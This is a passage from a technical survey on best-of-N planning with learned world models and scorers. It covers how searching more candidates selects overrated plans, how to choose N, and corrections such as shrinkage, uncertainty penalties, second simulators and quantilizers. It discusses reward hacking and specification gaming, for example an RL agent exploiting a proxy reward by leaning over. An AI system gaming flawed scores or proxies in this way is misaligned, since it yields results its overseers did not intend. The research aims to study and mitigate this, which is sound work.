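| Training tasks, new episodes | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Of these, unusual starting positions of the robot | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Tasks left out of the selector's training | 62.6% | 69.8% |

The gain on the training tasks has a 95% interval from 1.9 to 7.6 points. Success didn't improve in episodes where only the object layout had changed, and the policy already succeeded in 89% of those. Deciding when to search mattered a great deal, since considering the shifted plans at every decision achieved only a third of the gain in saved data.

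The ranking may come largely from learned rules such as "from this position, reach higher", so the improvement doesn't prove that the robot needed to predict the future. On the training tasks, a ranker given only the current situation and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full version.

### Exact scores for learned proposals

Unlike the planner in the kitchen, which needed better candidates, the one in *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) needed better scores. Pandya's small robot model has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. It receives exact positions and predicts future positions instead of generating video, so he could replace its parts one at a time.

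The planner scores 256 candidates, mostly noisy variations of the policy's proposal, over 12 steps. Pandya kept this learned proposal but calculated each candidate's score with the exact physics simulator. Coverage, the largest share of the target that the block covers during an episode, rose in all 15 training runs, by an average of 12.2 percentage points. Using exact physics only to generate the proposals did not detectably improve coverage. Since N stayed at 256 throughout, the experiment shows how much scoring errors reduce coverage at that N, but not how this effect changes with N.

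The model also greatly overestimated how well the winning plans would work. On average, it predicted that they would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, but they brought it only 1.2 pixels closer.

The training data had a gap similar to the one in the driving recordings. Demonstrations show only actions that a person chose, but the planner also has to score actions that nobody would choose. Pandya therefore trained a second version that also learned from the simulated results of randomly altered demonstrations.

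| Measure | Demonstrations only | With altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded actions (15 steps) | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Block position error on random actions (10 steps) | 14.8 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Rank correlation with true costs | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Coverage without search | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Coverage with search | 43.8% | 78.4% |

When the model was trained only on demonstrations, searching through 256 candidates made the robot perform much worse than following its policy directly. The model's error on recorded actions did not reveal the problem, because it was almost the same as the better version's. Even the better planner had no clear advantage in coverage over a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations, which reached 78.3% without search. The planner did finish the task more often, in 33% of episodes compared with 23% for the imitation policy.

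### Agents that predict web pages and text worlds

Two candidate actions for a web agent, such as clicking a link and typing a search, often differ far more than two samples from a robot policy. But the model that proposes actions in *WebEvolver* (2025) tends to propose the same ones repeatedly after training, so the agent prompts it for actions that differ from those it has already proposed.

WebDreamer established the propose–simulate–score pattern for web agents in 2024. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measured how much predicting the result of each action helps at N = 5. GPT-4o proposed five actions and chose one. It completed 21.8% of tasks when it saw only the actions, and 28.5% when it also saw a predicted next state for each. N was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the predictions rather than a larger search.

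The quality of the simulator matters too. *RLVR-World* (2025) kept the same language model as proposer and judge and changed only the simulator. The agent did significantly better with a simulator further trained with reinforcement learning than with one trained only on examples. Neither comparison varied N.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) compared N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates in two text worlds, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). Success on one attempt was highest at N = 8 in both, exceeding N = 1 by 5.3 points in ALFWorld and 3.4 points in ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, going from 8 to 16 candidates lowered success on one attempt but raised the measure for five attempts from 60.0% to 68.9%.

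A peak at N = 8 is what we would expect if the agent increasingly picks overrated actions, but it could also be due to chance. The agent did not execute the rejected actions, so we can't tell from these success rates whether any of them would have been better. Giving the simulator a memory of earlier experience affected success more than changing N did. It raised single-attempt success in ALFWorld from 56.7% to 68.7% but lowered success in ScienceWorld.

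*WebEvolver* tested agents with up to three candidates and one to three steps of lookahead. With the language model Llama-3.3-70B, one measure of prediction quality fell from 39.5 at depth 1 to 28.0 at depth 4 or more, while with GPT-4o it fell only from 35.7 to 32.9. The form of the prediction also limits depth. In *WebWorld* (2026), the agent could look five steps ahead when the simulator described pages in ordinary language, but only two when it wrote out their full code, because the code filled the model's input. More elaborate search methods helped little in *WebWorld*, and the researchers concluded that such simulators are more useful for producing training data than for choosing actions.

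### How accurate the judge must be

Suppose one of a web agent's five candidate actions is right, and the judge scores each action with an independent, normally distributed error. The chance that the right action gets the highest score then depends on pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge scores the right action above a given wrong one. The last column assumes a task with ten such decisions and no way to undo a mistake.

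| Pairwise accuracy | Right choice among five | Ten right choices in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 99% | 97% | 71% |

When there are 16 actions instead of five and still only one is right, a judge with 90% pairwise accuracy picks it 53% of the time. A real agent can often go back a page, so the last column is a worst case.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) examined how accurate a judge must be for more elaborate search to help language models with database queries and mathematics problems. Tree search and repeated correction were significantly better than ranking finished answers only when the judge was at least 90% accurate. The language models tested as judges were less accurate than this, and with them tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower and brought almost no gain.

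In *WebWorld*, agents improved substantially when the judge compared two predicted pages directly instead of scoring each one separately. One likely reason is that separate scores often tie, as they did in the kitchen. Comparing every pair takes 10 judgements for 5 candidates and 120 for 16. A knockout tournament takes only N − 1 judgements, but one wrong judgement can eliminate the best candidate.

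Neither method helps if all the candidates are bad. Best-of-N still executes one of them, and on a website the agent may not be able to undo the result, such as an order or a deletion. The correction loop in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* therefore starts when the judge has low confidence in all the current candidates. The loop protects the user only if the simulator predicts the harm. If the simulator predicts a harmless page after a click that deletes a file, the judge may approve the click.

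## Measuring the errors and choosing the number of candidates

Choosing N requires executing some plans, because predicted scores don't show when more candidates stop helping. This is safest in a simulator that the operator trusts, or in a test setting where a bad plan does little damage. The planner should use the same source of candidates, rollout length and scorer there as in normal use, because changing any of them can change the errors. Iyengar found this for the source of candidates on three programming tests, where the rate at which wrong programs pass is correlated with the single-attempt success rate of the language model that writes them.

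### Executing random candidates and winners

The first step is to collect starting states like those the planner will face, draw a pool of candidates at each, and execute two samples from each pool. One sample is picked at random, and the other contains the winners at several values of N, such as 1, 10 and 100. The random candidates give the spread of true values, t, and the spread of ordinary errors, s. The winners show how accurate the simulator is on the plans a robot would carry out.

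Comparing the two samples can show whether the simulator is less accurate on winning candidates than on ordinary ones. With t = 1 and s = 0.5, the formula for normal errors predicts an average overstatement of 0.56 at N = 100. If the executed winners instead fall short of their scores by an average of 1.5, the simulator is much less accurate on winners.

If the trusted simulator can execute a whole pool of K candidates, one pool gives an estimate for every N up to K. Gui and colleagues use the formula

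average true value at N = Σ [C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N)] × v(j), summed from j = N to K

Here v(j) is the true value of the candidate with the jth lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that candidate j has the highest score among N candidates drawn from the pool. Suppose four candidates, ordered from lowest to highest score, have true values 1, 3, 5 and 2. The estimates for N = 1 to 4 are 2.75, 3.17, 2.75 and 2, so the best N is 2. Replacing the true values with predicted scores gives the predicted curve. The operator should average both curves over all starting states and plot them against N, so that the gap between them shows the overstatement at each N.

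This formula doesn't work for CEM because its later candidates depend on the earlier ones. For CEM, the operator has to run searches with different numbers of rounds and candidates and execute their final plans. These runs also give the adversarial rate. A physical robot often can't return to the same state, but the operator can choose N at random for each new attempt. If chance affects the result after a plan is chosen, the operator has to run several continuations for each plan, as in the held-out oracle.

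### Comparing the top candidates

The next step is to check whether differences in predicted score among the leading candidates reflect differences in true value. The operator executes, say, the ten highest-scoring candidates at each starting state, subtracts that state's averages from the scores and the true values, and fits a line that predicts true value from score. With a slope of 0.4, a candidate that scores 2 points higher than another is worth 0.8 more on average. If the slope is zero, ranking these candidates by score is useless, and if it is negative, the planner would do better to pick lower-scoring ones among them.

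Subtracting the averages keeps differences between easy and hard situations out of the slope. The slope is also a better measure than a correlation, because leading candidates have similar scores, which lowers the correlation even if the scores are just as informative. In the normal model, the slope is the same for leading candidates as for random ones, so a lower slope among the leading candidates is a warning against a larger N.

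*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) used a simpler test. A vision-language model picked the best candidate in each of 50 groups twice, once from imagined rollouts and once from true ones. The two picks matched in 82%, 90% and 78% of groups in three kinds of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 52%, 64% and 44% for a competing world model. Frequent mismatches are a good reason to reject a simulator. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high match rate is weaker evidence for trusting one, because the judge can pick the same bad plan both times. The test also counts a switch between two nearly equal plans the same as a switch to a much worse plan.

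### How many trials rule out a rare error

The operator also needs to estimate p, the fraction of candidates with a false score, and must first define a false score, for example as any score more than 3 points too high. If n random candidates contain no false scores, a reasonable upper limit for p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/n.

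No errors in 300 trials is therefore still consistent with an error rate p of about 1%, and one error is consistent with 1.6%. At p = 1%, best-of-100 picks an erroneous winner 63% of the time, so 300 random trials without an error are very weak evidence that N = 100 is safe.

Executing winners is far more efficient than executing random candidates. If 300 winners at N = 100 contain no error, the chance of an erroneous winner is at most about 1%, by the same reasoning. If false scores always win, p is then at most about 0.01%, because a correct winner means that none of the 100 candidates in its batch had a false score. Reaching that limit with random candidates would take about 30,000 executions.

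Both limits assume independent trials. If false scores cluster in certain situations, 300 trials from ten starting states provide much less evidence than 300 trials from 300 states.

### Weighing better candidates against rare errors

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 and scores are exact, apart from rare false scores that always win. An erroneous winner is worth −5. If the batch contains no false score, the planner gets the best of N candidates, which is worth m on average. The expected value is

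m(1 − p)^N − 5[1 − (1 − p)^N]

| N | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 50 | −0.61 | 1.90 | 2.21 |
| 100 | −2.25 | 1.79 | 2.43 |
| 400 | −4.86 | 0.34 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | −5.00 | −1.97 | 2.46 |

The value peaks between N = 50 and N = 60 for p = 0.001, and near N = 400 for p = 0.0001. For p = 0.01, the best N is only 8, and 300 random trials without an error aren't enough to rule out a p that high.

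One more candidate raises m by roughly 1/(Nm) and adds a chance p of losing m + 5. Setting the gain equal to the expected loss gives N ≈ 1/(p × m × (m + 5)). This estimate is slightly too high, but it shows that the best N is almost inversely proportional to p. The best N also falls as errors become more damaging. For p = 0.001, it would fall to 10 if an error broke the robot's gripper, with damage of 50 instead of 5.

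An operator who knows only that p lies between 0.0001 and 0.001 should lean towards the smaller N. Choosing N = 400 loses about 1.6 points if p is 0.001, while choosing N = 50 loses less than 0.5 points if p is 0.0001. N = 100 is within a quarter of a point of the best value in both cases.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports similarly low numbers for language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program that passes was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

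The benefit of a larger N also depends on how the candidates vary. Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound for candidates spread around a good proposal. In this bound, the gap to the best nearby action shrinks like N^(−1/d), where d is the number of quantities that vary. Halving the gap takes 4 times as many candidates if two quantities vary, but 1,024 times as many if ten do. Their planner varies the gripper's target position around a corrected proposal and uses only 6 candidates per decision. It succeeded in 72%, 82% and 78% of attempts in the three kinds of tasks. An older sampling method with 16 candidates reached 46%, 50% and 76%, although it used exact rollouts. Improving the source of candidates may therefore help more than raising N.

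### Smaller errors or fewer false scores

A simulator can become more accurate by making smaller ordinary errors or by producing fewer false scores, and the two improvements call for different changes to N. In the example, adding normally distributed ordinary errors with standard deviation s reduces the value of a winner without a false score from m to m/√(1 + s²).

| Simulator | s | p | Best N (approximate) | Value at best N |
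|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.001 | 45 | 1.27 |
| Ordinary errors halved | 0.5 | 0.001 | 50 | 1.67 |
| No ordinary errors | 0 | 0.001 | 55 | 1.90 |
| A tenth as many false scores | 1 | 0.0001 | 320 | 1.83 |

Even removing the ordinary errors completely hardly changes how many candidates the planner should score, but making false scores ten times rarer raises the best N about sevenfold. The operator has to use the larger N to get the full benefit, since leaving N at 45 gives a value of only 1.53.

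Gui and colleagues found the same pattern for errors with no sharp line between ordinary and false. They used Student's t distributions, whose tails get thinner as the parameter ν increases. With equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the best N was 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these numbers.

One suggested way to check the tail of the error distribution is to plot, on a logarithmic scale, the fraction of bad candidates that score above each level. If errors are independent of true values and true values are bounded, a line that keeps getting steeper means that adding candidates keeps helping, a straight line means that the benefit levels off, and a line that flattens out means that the winner's true value eventually falls back to that of a random candidate. The sample has to be large enough to include the extreme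 scores.

### Confirming the choice on new problems

Picking the N with the best test result is also a selection among noisy estimates. Suppose eight values of N all have a true success rate of 70%, and the operator tests each on 100 separate problems. The best of the eight results will average about 76.5%. Testing all eight on the same problems reduces this bias, but a fair estimate still requires testing the chosen N on problems that weren't used to choose it. The same applies to choosing a rollout length H, and trying every combination of N and H adds more estimates to select from.

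Gui and colleagues tested such a procedure on their 65 combinations of reward model and task. On half of the data, they checked whether the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. If it was, they chose the best of eight values of N up to 32. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. On the other half of the data, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations where the top eighth was worse than average, but by only 0.85 points on average over all 65.

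*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* notes that the best N is easy to find if the curve has a single peak. Gui and colleagues prove that it does whenever average true value first rises and then falls as the score increases. The operator can then stop at the first N where adding another candidate no longer helps, provided the estimates are precise enough. A mixture of easy and hard situations can produce several peaks, and each group may then need its own N.

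### Why average prediction error misleads

Developers usually report a simulator's average prediction error on recordings that they kept out of training. This measure requires no planning, but it misses mistakes that the held-out data share and counts errors that don't affect the choice. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested 55 grid-world simulators that differed in the size of their errors and in which parts of the state the errors affected. Two simulators whose total errors differed by 1% led to 97% and 37% planning success. The rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error in the parts of the state that mattered to the task. Those parts changed from task to task, so which of two simulators was better could also change.

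Much of the error can be common to all candidates. Suppose two plans end at positions 1 and 3, where higher is better, but the simulator predicts 4 for both. The average squared error is 5. Of this, 4 comes from the average prediction being 2 too high, and 1 from missing the difference between the plans. Correcting the average gives predictions of 2 and 2, which reduces the squared error to 1 but doesn't help the planner choose. Correcting only the difference gives 3 and 5, which leaves a squared error of 4 but identifies the better plan.

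Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, used the true outcomes of real candidates to correct either the error shared by all candidates or the differences in error between them. They tested four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidates per state from the last round of a CEM search. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared part, although it left more error. Correcting only the shared part was not clearly better in any of the 16.

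In a test with another world model, however, correcting the shared part of the error helped more on two tasks. A shared error in the predicted states can change the ranking when the score is a distance to a goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two plans end at 1 and −2, so the first is closer. If both predictions are off by +1, they become 2 and −1, and the second plan looks closer.

Min and colleagues applied the distance score to the real outcomes as well as the predicted ones, which separates errors in the prediction from errors in the score. For the world model LeWM, scoring the real outcomes raised the rank correlation with the true results from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT. On Cube the correlation stayed near zero, so a perfect prediction would not have helped the planner rank those candidates.

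Even measuring errors in the predicted differences between candidates can't replace executing the plans. In one training experiment, this error fell by 8.4% on Reacher, but planning success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

### A certificate for each decision

A single N for all decisions wastes computation where the best candidate is obvious and is risky where the simulator has little data. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a method called CURE that adds candidates only when the training data cover them well enough. Its certificate compares the planner with each alternative action b:

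certificate = (predicted value of the planner's choice − predicted value of b) − ε × D

Here ε is the simulator's typical error in comparing actions, estimated on held-out recordings. D is large if either action is rare in the training data. For a single scene and a planner that always picks action a, D is √(1/f(a) + 1/f(b)), where f is the fraction of similar recordings that contain a given action.

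Suppose ε is 0.05 and a appears in half of the recordings. If b appears in a quarter of them, the planner's choice must have a predicted advantage of at least 0.12 for the certificate to be positive. If b appears in only 0.5% of them, the required advantage is 0.71. A decision passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every action with enough data.

A second rule decides when to search more. Any action whose predicted value is within 2ε of the leader's counts as too close to separate, since the leader's score could be ε too high and the other's ε too low. With ε = 0.05 and scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.65, the second action is too close and the third is not. The next step depends on which actions are too close:

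- If none are, the planner executes the leader.
- If any of them has too little training data, CURE calls for new recordings of it.
- Otherwise, CURE doubles the number of rollouts for these actions and the number of candidates, adding only actions with enough data, and checks again until it reaches a decision or uses up its computing budget.

Single errors can be larger than ε, which is an average, so the factor of 2ε is not a guarantee. The rule can also use its whole budget on two equally good actions, even though choosing either would lose nothing.

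Kim and colleagues tested CURE on simulated physics, a simulated robot arm, and a tabletop block-pushing task. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 for an average random one. In the simulated block task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was selected by PSNR, a standard measure of image accuracy, the selected decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for those left out.

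More candidates helped only when the recordings included enough examples of rare actions. When 5% of the recordings showed something other than the usual action, going from 16 to 128 candidates lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with the ordinary simulator, and from 0.39 to 0.18 with a version that gave extra weight to rare actions in training. When only 0.5% of the recordings showed other actions, the same increase in candidates raised regret with the ordinary simulator slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging 16 rollouts per action instead of using one still left regret above 0.68 at that percentage.

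Averaged over four test domains, CURE lowered regret from 0.69 to 0.39 with the least data, from 0.26 to 0.18 with a moderate amount and from 0.13 to 0.11 with the most. With the least data, the improvement came mainly from 300 new recordings of poorly covered actions. Without them, regret fell only to 0.60. Extra rollouts contributed less, and omitting them with moderate data raised regret only from 0.178 to 0.192.

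The certificate is also strict. In the block task with the most data, it passed only 37% of decisions, although regret was already close to zero. An operator who executes only certified plans would therefore reject many that work.

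## Correcting the scores and the selection rule

Besides setting N, an operator can have the planner adjust each score before comparing candidates, or use a selection rule that doesn't always pick the top-scoring candidate. Each remedy works against some kinds of error but does little about others.

### Shrinking scores towards a prior mean

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. The decision-maker treats each score as uncertain evidence, combines it with what was known about such candidates beforehand, and compares the results. When true values and errors are normal, this gives

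corrected score = prior mean + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (score − prior mean)

The correction multiplies a score's distance from the prior mean (the average true value of candidates of that kind) by the score's reliability. With t = s = 1 and a prior mean of 0, the reliability is one half, so the correction halves every score. The winner of 100 candidates has an average score of 3.55, which becomes 1.77, its average true value. The forecast is now right on average, but the planner still executes the same candidate, because halving every score does not change their order. One reader of the essay concludes that the correction mostly helps people budget for a lower result.

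Correcting the scores can change the winner when some scores are more reliable than others. In the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar candidates, the familiar scores have a reliability of 0.92 and a prior mean of 0, while the unfamiliar scores have a reliability of 0.1 and a prior mean of −1.

| | Best familiar candidate | Best unfamiliar candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.6 | 3.9 |
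| Average corrected score | 2.4 | −0.5 |

An unfamiliar candidate would now need a raw score of about 33 to match the best familiar one, so the planner almost always executes a familiar plan. The winner's average true value rises from 0.3 to 2.4. With 1,000 candidates, it rises from −0.2 to 3.1, so a larger search helps again.

These figures hold only if the operator knows how large the errors are in each group. If the operator believes the unfamiliar scores have an error of 1 when it is really 3, they will assume those scores have a reliability of one half. An unfamiliar candidate then still wins about 17% of decisions, compared with 74% without correction. Another reader of the essay objects that the corrected scores depend on prior estimates that may also be wrong, so the correction could hide old mistakes.

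The formula also handles rare false scores badly, because it assumes normal errors. Suppose true values have a standard normal distribution and scores are exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a true value of −5 and gets a false score anywhere between 0 and 10. A score of 3 is then false about 2% of the time, a score of 4 about 43%, and a score of 5 more than 98%. The expected true value is highest at a score of about 3.2 and falls to −4.9 at a score of 5. A planner with the right model of its errors would therefore skip a top scorer whose score is implausibly high, but multiplying all the scores by the same fraction leaves that candidate ranked first.

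### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimism, in this technical sense, means comparing candidates by

score − λ × u

where u is an estimate of how large the error in that score could be, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with two groups, u would be 0.3 for familiar candidates and 3 for unfamiliar ones. With λ = 1, the best familiar candidate averages 2.3 and the best unfamiliar one 0.9. The rule doesn't need a prior mean, but it does need a u that is large where the errors are large. If λ is too high, the planner picks the least uncertain candidate even when it is a poor one.

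Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, applied this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Both train several models of the environment on the recordings. MOReL compares the models' predictions for each state and action. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, it treats that step as unknown, and an imagined rollout that takes the step ends with a large penalty. MOPO reduces every step's reward by an amount proportional to the step's estimated uncertainty, with no threshold, so a plan can still include a doubtful step if the reward is high enough.

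Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and 90% of the error variance is common to all five. Their predictions then have a standard deviation of only about 0.32 around their average. If the errors were independent, this spread would imply a standard error of about 0.14 for the average, but the actual figure is about 0.96. Models trained on the same recordings share errors caused by wrong labels and gaps in the data. On the Wall task, where the stored positions were wrong, a penalty for disagreement among five predictors raised success less than the round-trip check did. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models make similar mistakes.

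### Favouring typical candidates

A planner can also penalize candidates for being unusual, on the theory that a scorer is least reliable on them. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary answers. On an unusual answer the network reproduces these features badly, and its squared error serves as the penalty u. They used answers to GSM8K questions as training data for the network, then tested it on all three of their benchmarks, where accuracy with the reward model alone had dropped at large N. At N = 512 the results were:

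| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On two of the tests, the best method was the planner's equivalent of ignoring the score and picking the most typical answer. Much of the gain there came from relying less on a bad reward model. The choice of features also mattered. When the network instead had to reproduce a random network's output, as in the older method that inspired this one, accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512.

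Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, measure typicality without training a network. They choose the candidate with the highest

score + β × average similarity to all N candidates

If three of four plans have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the fourth, the three each have an average similarity of 0.75 and the fourth has an average of 0.4, counting each plan's similarity of 1 to itself. With β = 2, the fourth plan wins only if its score is more than 0.7 higher than the others'.

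Plain best-of-N can start choosing worse answers at a small N when the scorer has learned from noisy labels. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality fell beyond N = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Jinnai and colleagues tested their rule with up to 128 answers per prompt and three weak reward models, whose scores had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold reward. The rule beat best-of-N in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and dataset, so β has to be tuned, but ten held-out prompts were enough to find a good value. The rule also compares every pair of candidates, or 8,128 pairs at N = 128.

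Both methods discard good plans that are unusual, and neither detects an overrated plan that looks ordinary. The second weakness is serious for planners that search hard. On Wall and Cube, novelty scores barely distinguished CEM's failing plans from working ones. Similarity to other candidates also fails to identify overrated plans once most candidates exploit the same error.

### Re-scoring the finalists with another simulator

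A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests examining the leading options most closely and trying to prove they are worse than they look. A planner can do this by running its best few candidates through a second simulator.

If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, they did not affect the choice of winner, so its score for the winner is unbiased. With t = s = 1 and N = 100, the second simulator gives the winner an average score of 1.77 instead of 3.55. If the two simulators' errors are the same size and have correlation c, the second score keeps a fraction c of the first score's overstatement, so it averages 2.66 at c = 0.5.

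Re-scoring can also stop rare false scores from winning. Suppose the planner re-scores its ten best candidates in a second simulator, gives each the lower of its two scores, and executes the one with the highest result. Assume both simulators are exact apart from false scores. In the first simulator, a fraction p = 0.001 of candidates get a false score that beats every accurate one. The overlap is the share of these candidates that the second simulator also overrates. A candidate with a false score wins only if both simulators overrate it, so p times the overlap replaces p in the earlier formula.

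| Overlap | Erroneous winner at N = 100 | At N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no benefit) | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The second simulator has to run only ten rollouts per decision, so at N = 100 it could be ten times slower per rollout than the first and only double the total computation.

Simulators that learn from similar data may make many of the same errors. In the dashcam test described earlier, Vista missed the collision in 91 of 100 scenes and GEM missed it in 88, so GEM must have repeated at least 79 of Vista's 91 misses, or about 87%. A physics engine would be a better second simulator to pair with a learned model because it doesn't learn from recordings, although it can make its own errors about friction or contact. Even with two different simulators, both sets of scores contain the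 judge's errors if the same vision-language model scores all the predicted images.

An operator can estimate the overlap by taking candidates that the first simulator is known to have overrated and scoring them with the second. The estimate requires many examples. If the second simulator overrates none of 20 such candidates, the overlap could still be as high as 14%, which allows an erroneous winner in 1.4% of decisions at N = 100.

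### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a different selection rule, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the candidates from a trusted source by score, picks one at random from the top fraction f (the top tenth if f = 0.1), and executes it.

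No candidate becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the source. For best-of-N the limit is N times, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table assumes that true values are standard normal, false scores always rank highest, and p = 0.001.

| Rule | Average true value if all scores are exact | Chance of an erroneous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.0% |
| Random from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1.0% |
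| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| Random from the top 1% | 2.67 | 10% |

A quantilizer with f = 0.01 is therefore no safer than best-of-100 against rare false scores. It does slightly better on average because 37% of best-of-100 winners come from outside the top 1%. Its main advantage is that the chance of an erroneous choice doesn't grow as the planner scores more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the quantilizer picks from the top 100 and that chance stays at 10%, while best-of-10,000 would choose erroneously almost every time.

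Taylor also proved a guarantee about the average result, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends. If scores never understate true values and overstate them by at most k on average under the source, a quantilizer's choice is overstated by at most k/f on average. With k = 0.05, this bound is 0.5 for f = 0.1 and 5 for f = 0.01. If k is all the designer knows about the errors, no other rule gives a better guarantee.

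The guarantee fails if scores can also be too low. Suppose 99% of candidates score 1 point too low and 1% score 99 points too high. The average error is zero, but if the overrated candidates rank highest, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 always picks one of them. Carey proves that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating the source has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three games by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot should move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizing agent in all three games, but only one of them, with f = 0.01 in Hopper, clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers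 did somewhat worse than plain imitation. He also notes that other researchers independently arrived at the same rule in 2017, for planning with a learned world model.

A quantilizer is only as safe as the source it samples from. If 5% of the source's candidates have falsely high scores that rank above all the others, the top 1% will consist entirely of those candidates. The bound also covers only a single decision, so over ten decisions with f = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the source.

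### Weighting candidates by their scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a rule between best-of-N and random choice. It gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − c)/β)

and draws one with probability proportional to its weight. The rule sets the cutoff c so that the weights average 1. Suppose four candidates have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, c is 0.67, and the probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 0.25, the top candidate always wins, and with a very large β all four are about equally likely. Because the highest possible score limits the weight, more search can't make a false score arbitrarily likely to win.

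Huang and colleagues prove that this rule is better than best-of-N in the worst case. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary candidates. With the best β, the limit on the loss shrinks in proportion to ε, whereas the limit for best-of-N with the best N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore lowers the first limit by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of about 100. The best β depends on ε and on how often the source proposes good candidates, and the operator may know neither.

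They compared the two rules on GSM8K with answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to an unselected answer, for up to 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

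The weighted draw prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but did not improve results with the two largest. The comparison also favours the weighted draw, because the researchers used the best β for each case but left N at its maximum for best-of-N. Yu and colleagues consider the method too cautious, since it limits departures from the source even when the scorer is unlikely to be wrong about them.

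Sriraman and Block (2026) view best-of-N more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly outperformed the weighted draw, either giving better results or needing fewer samples for the same results. They also measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random one from the source. By this measure, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. To keep quality from falling when N is too large, they propose picking at random from the top N/M of N candidates, which is a quantilizer with f = 1/M.

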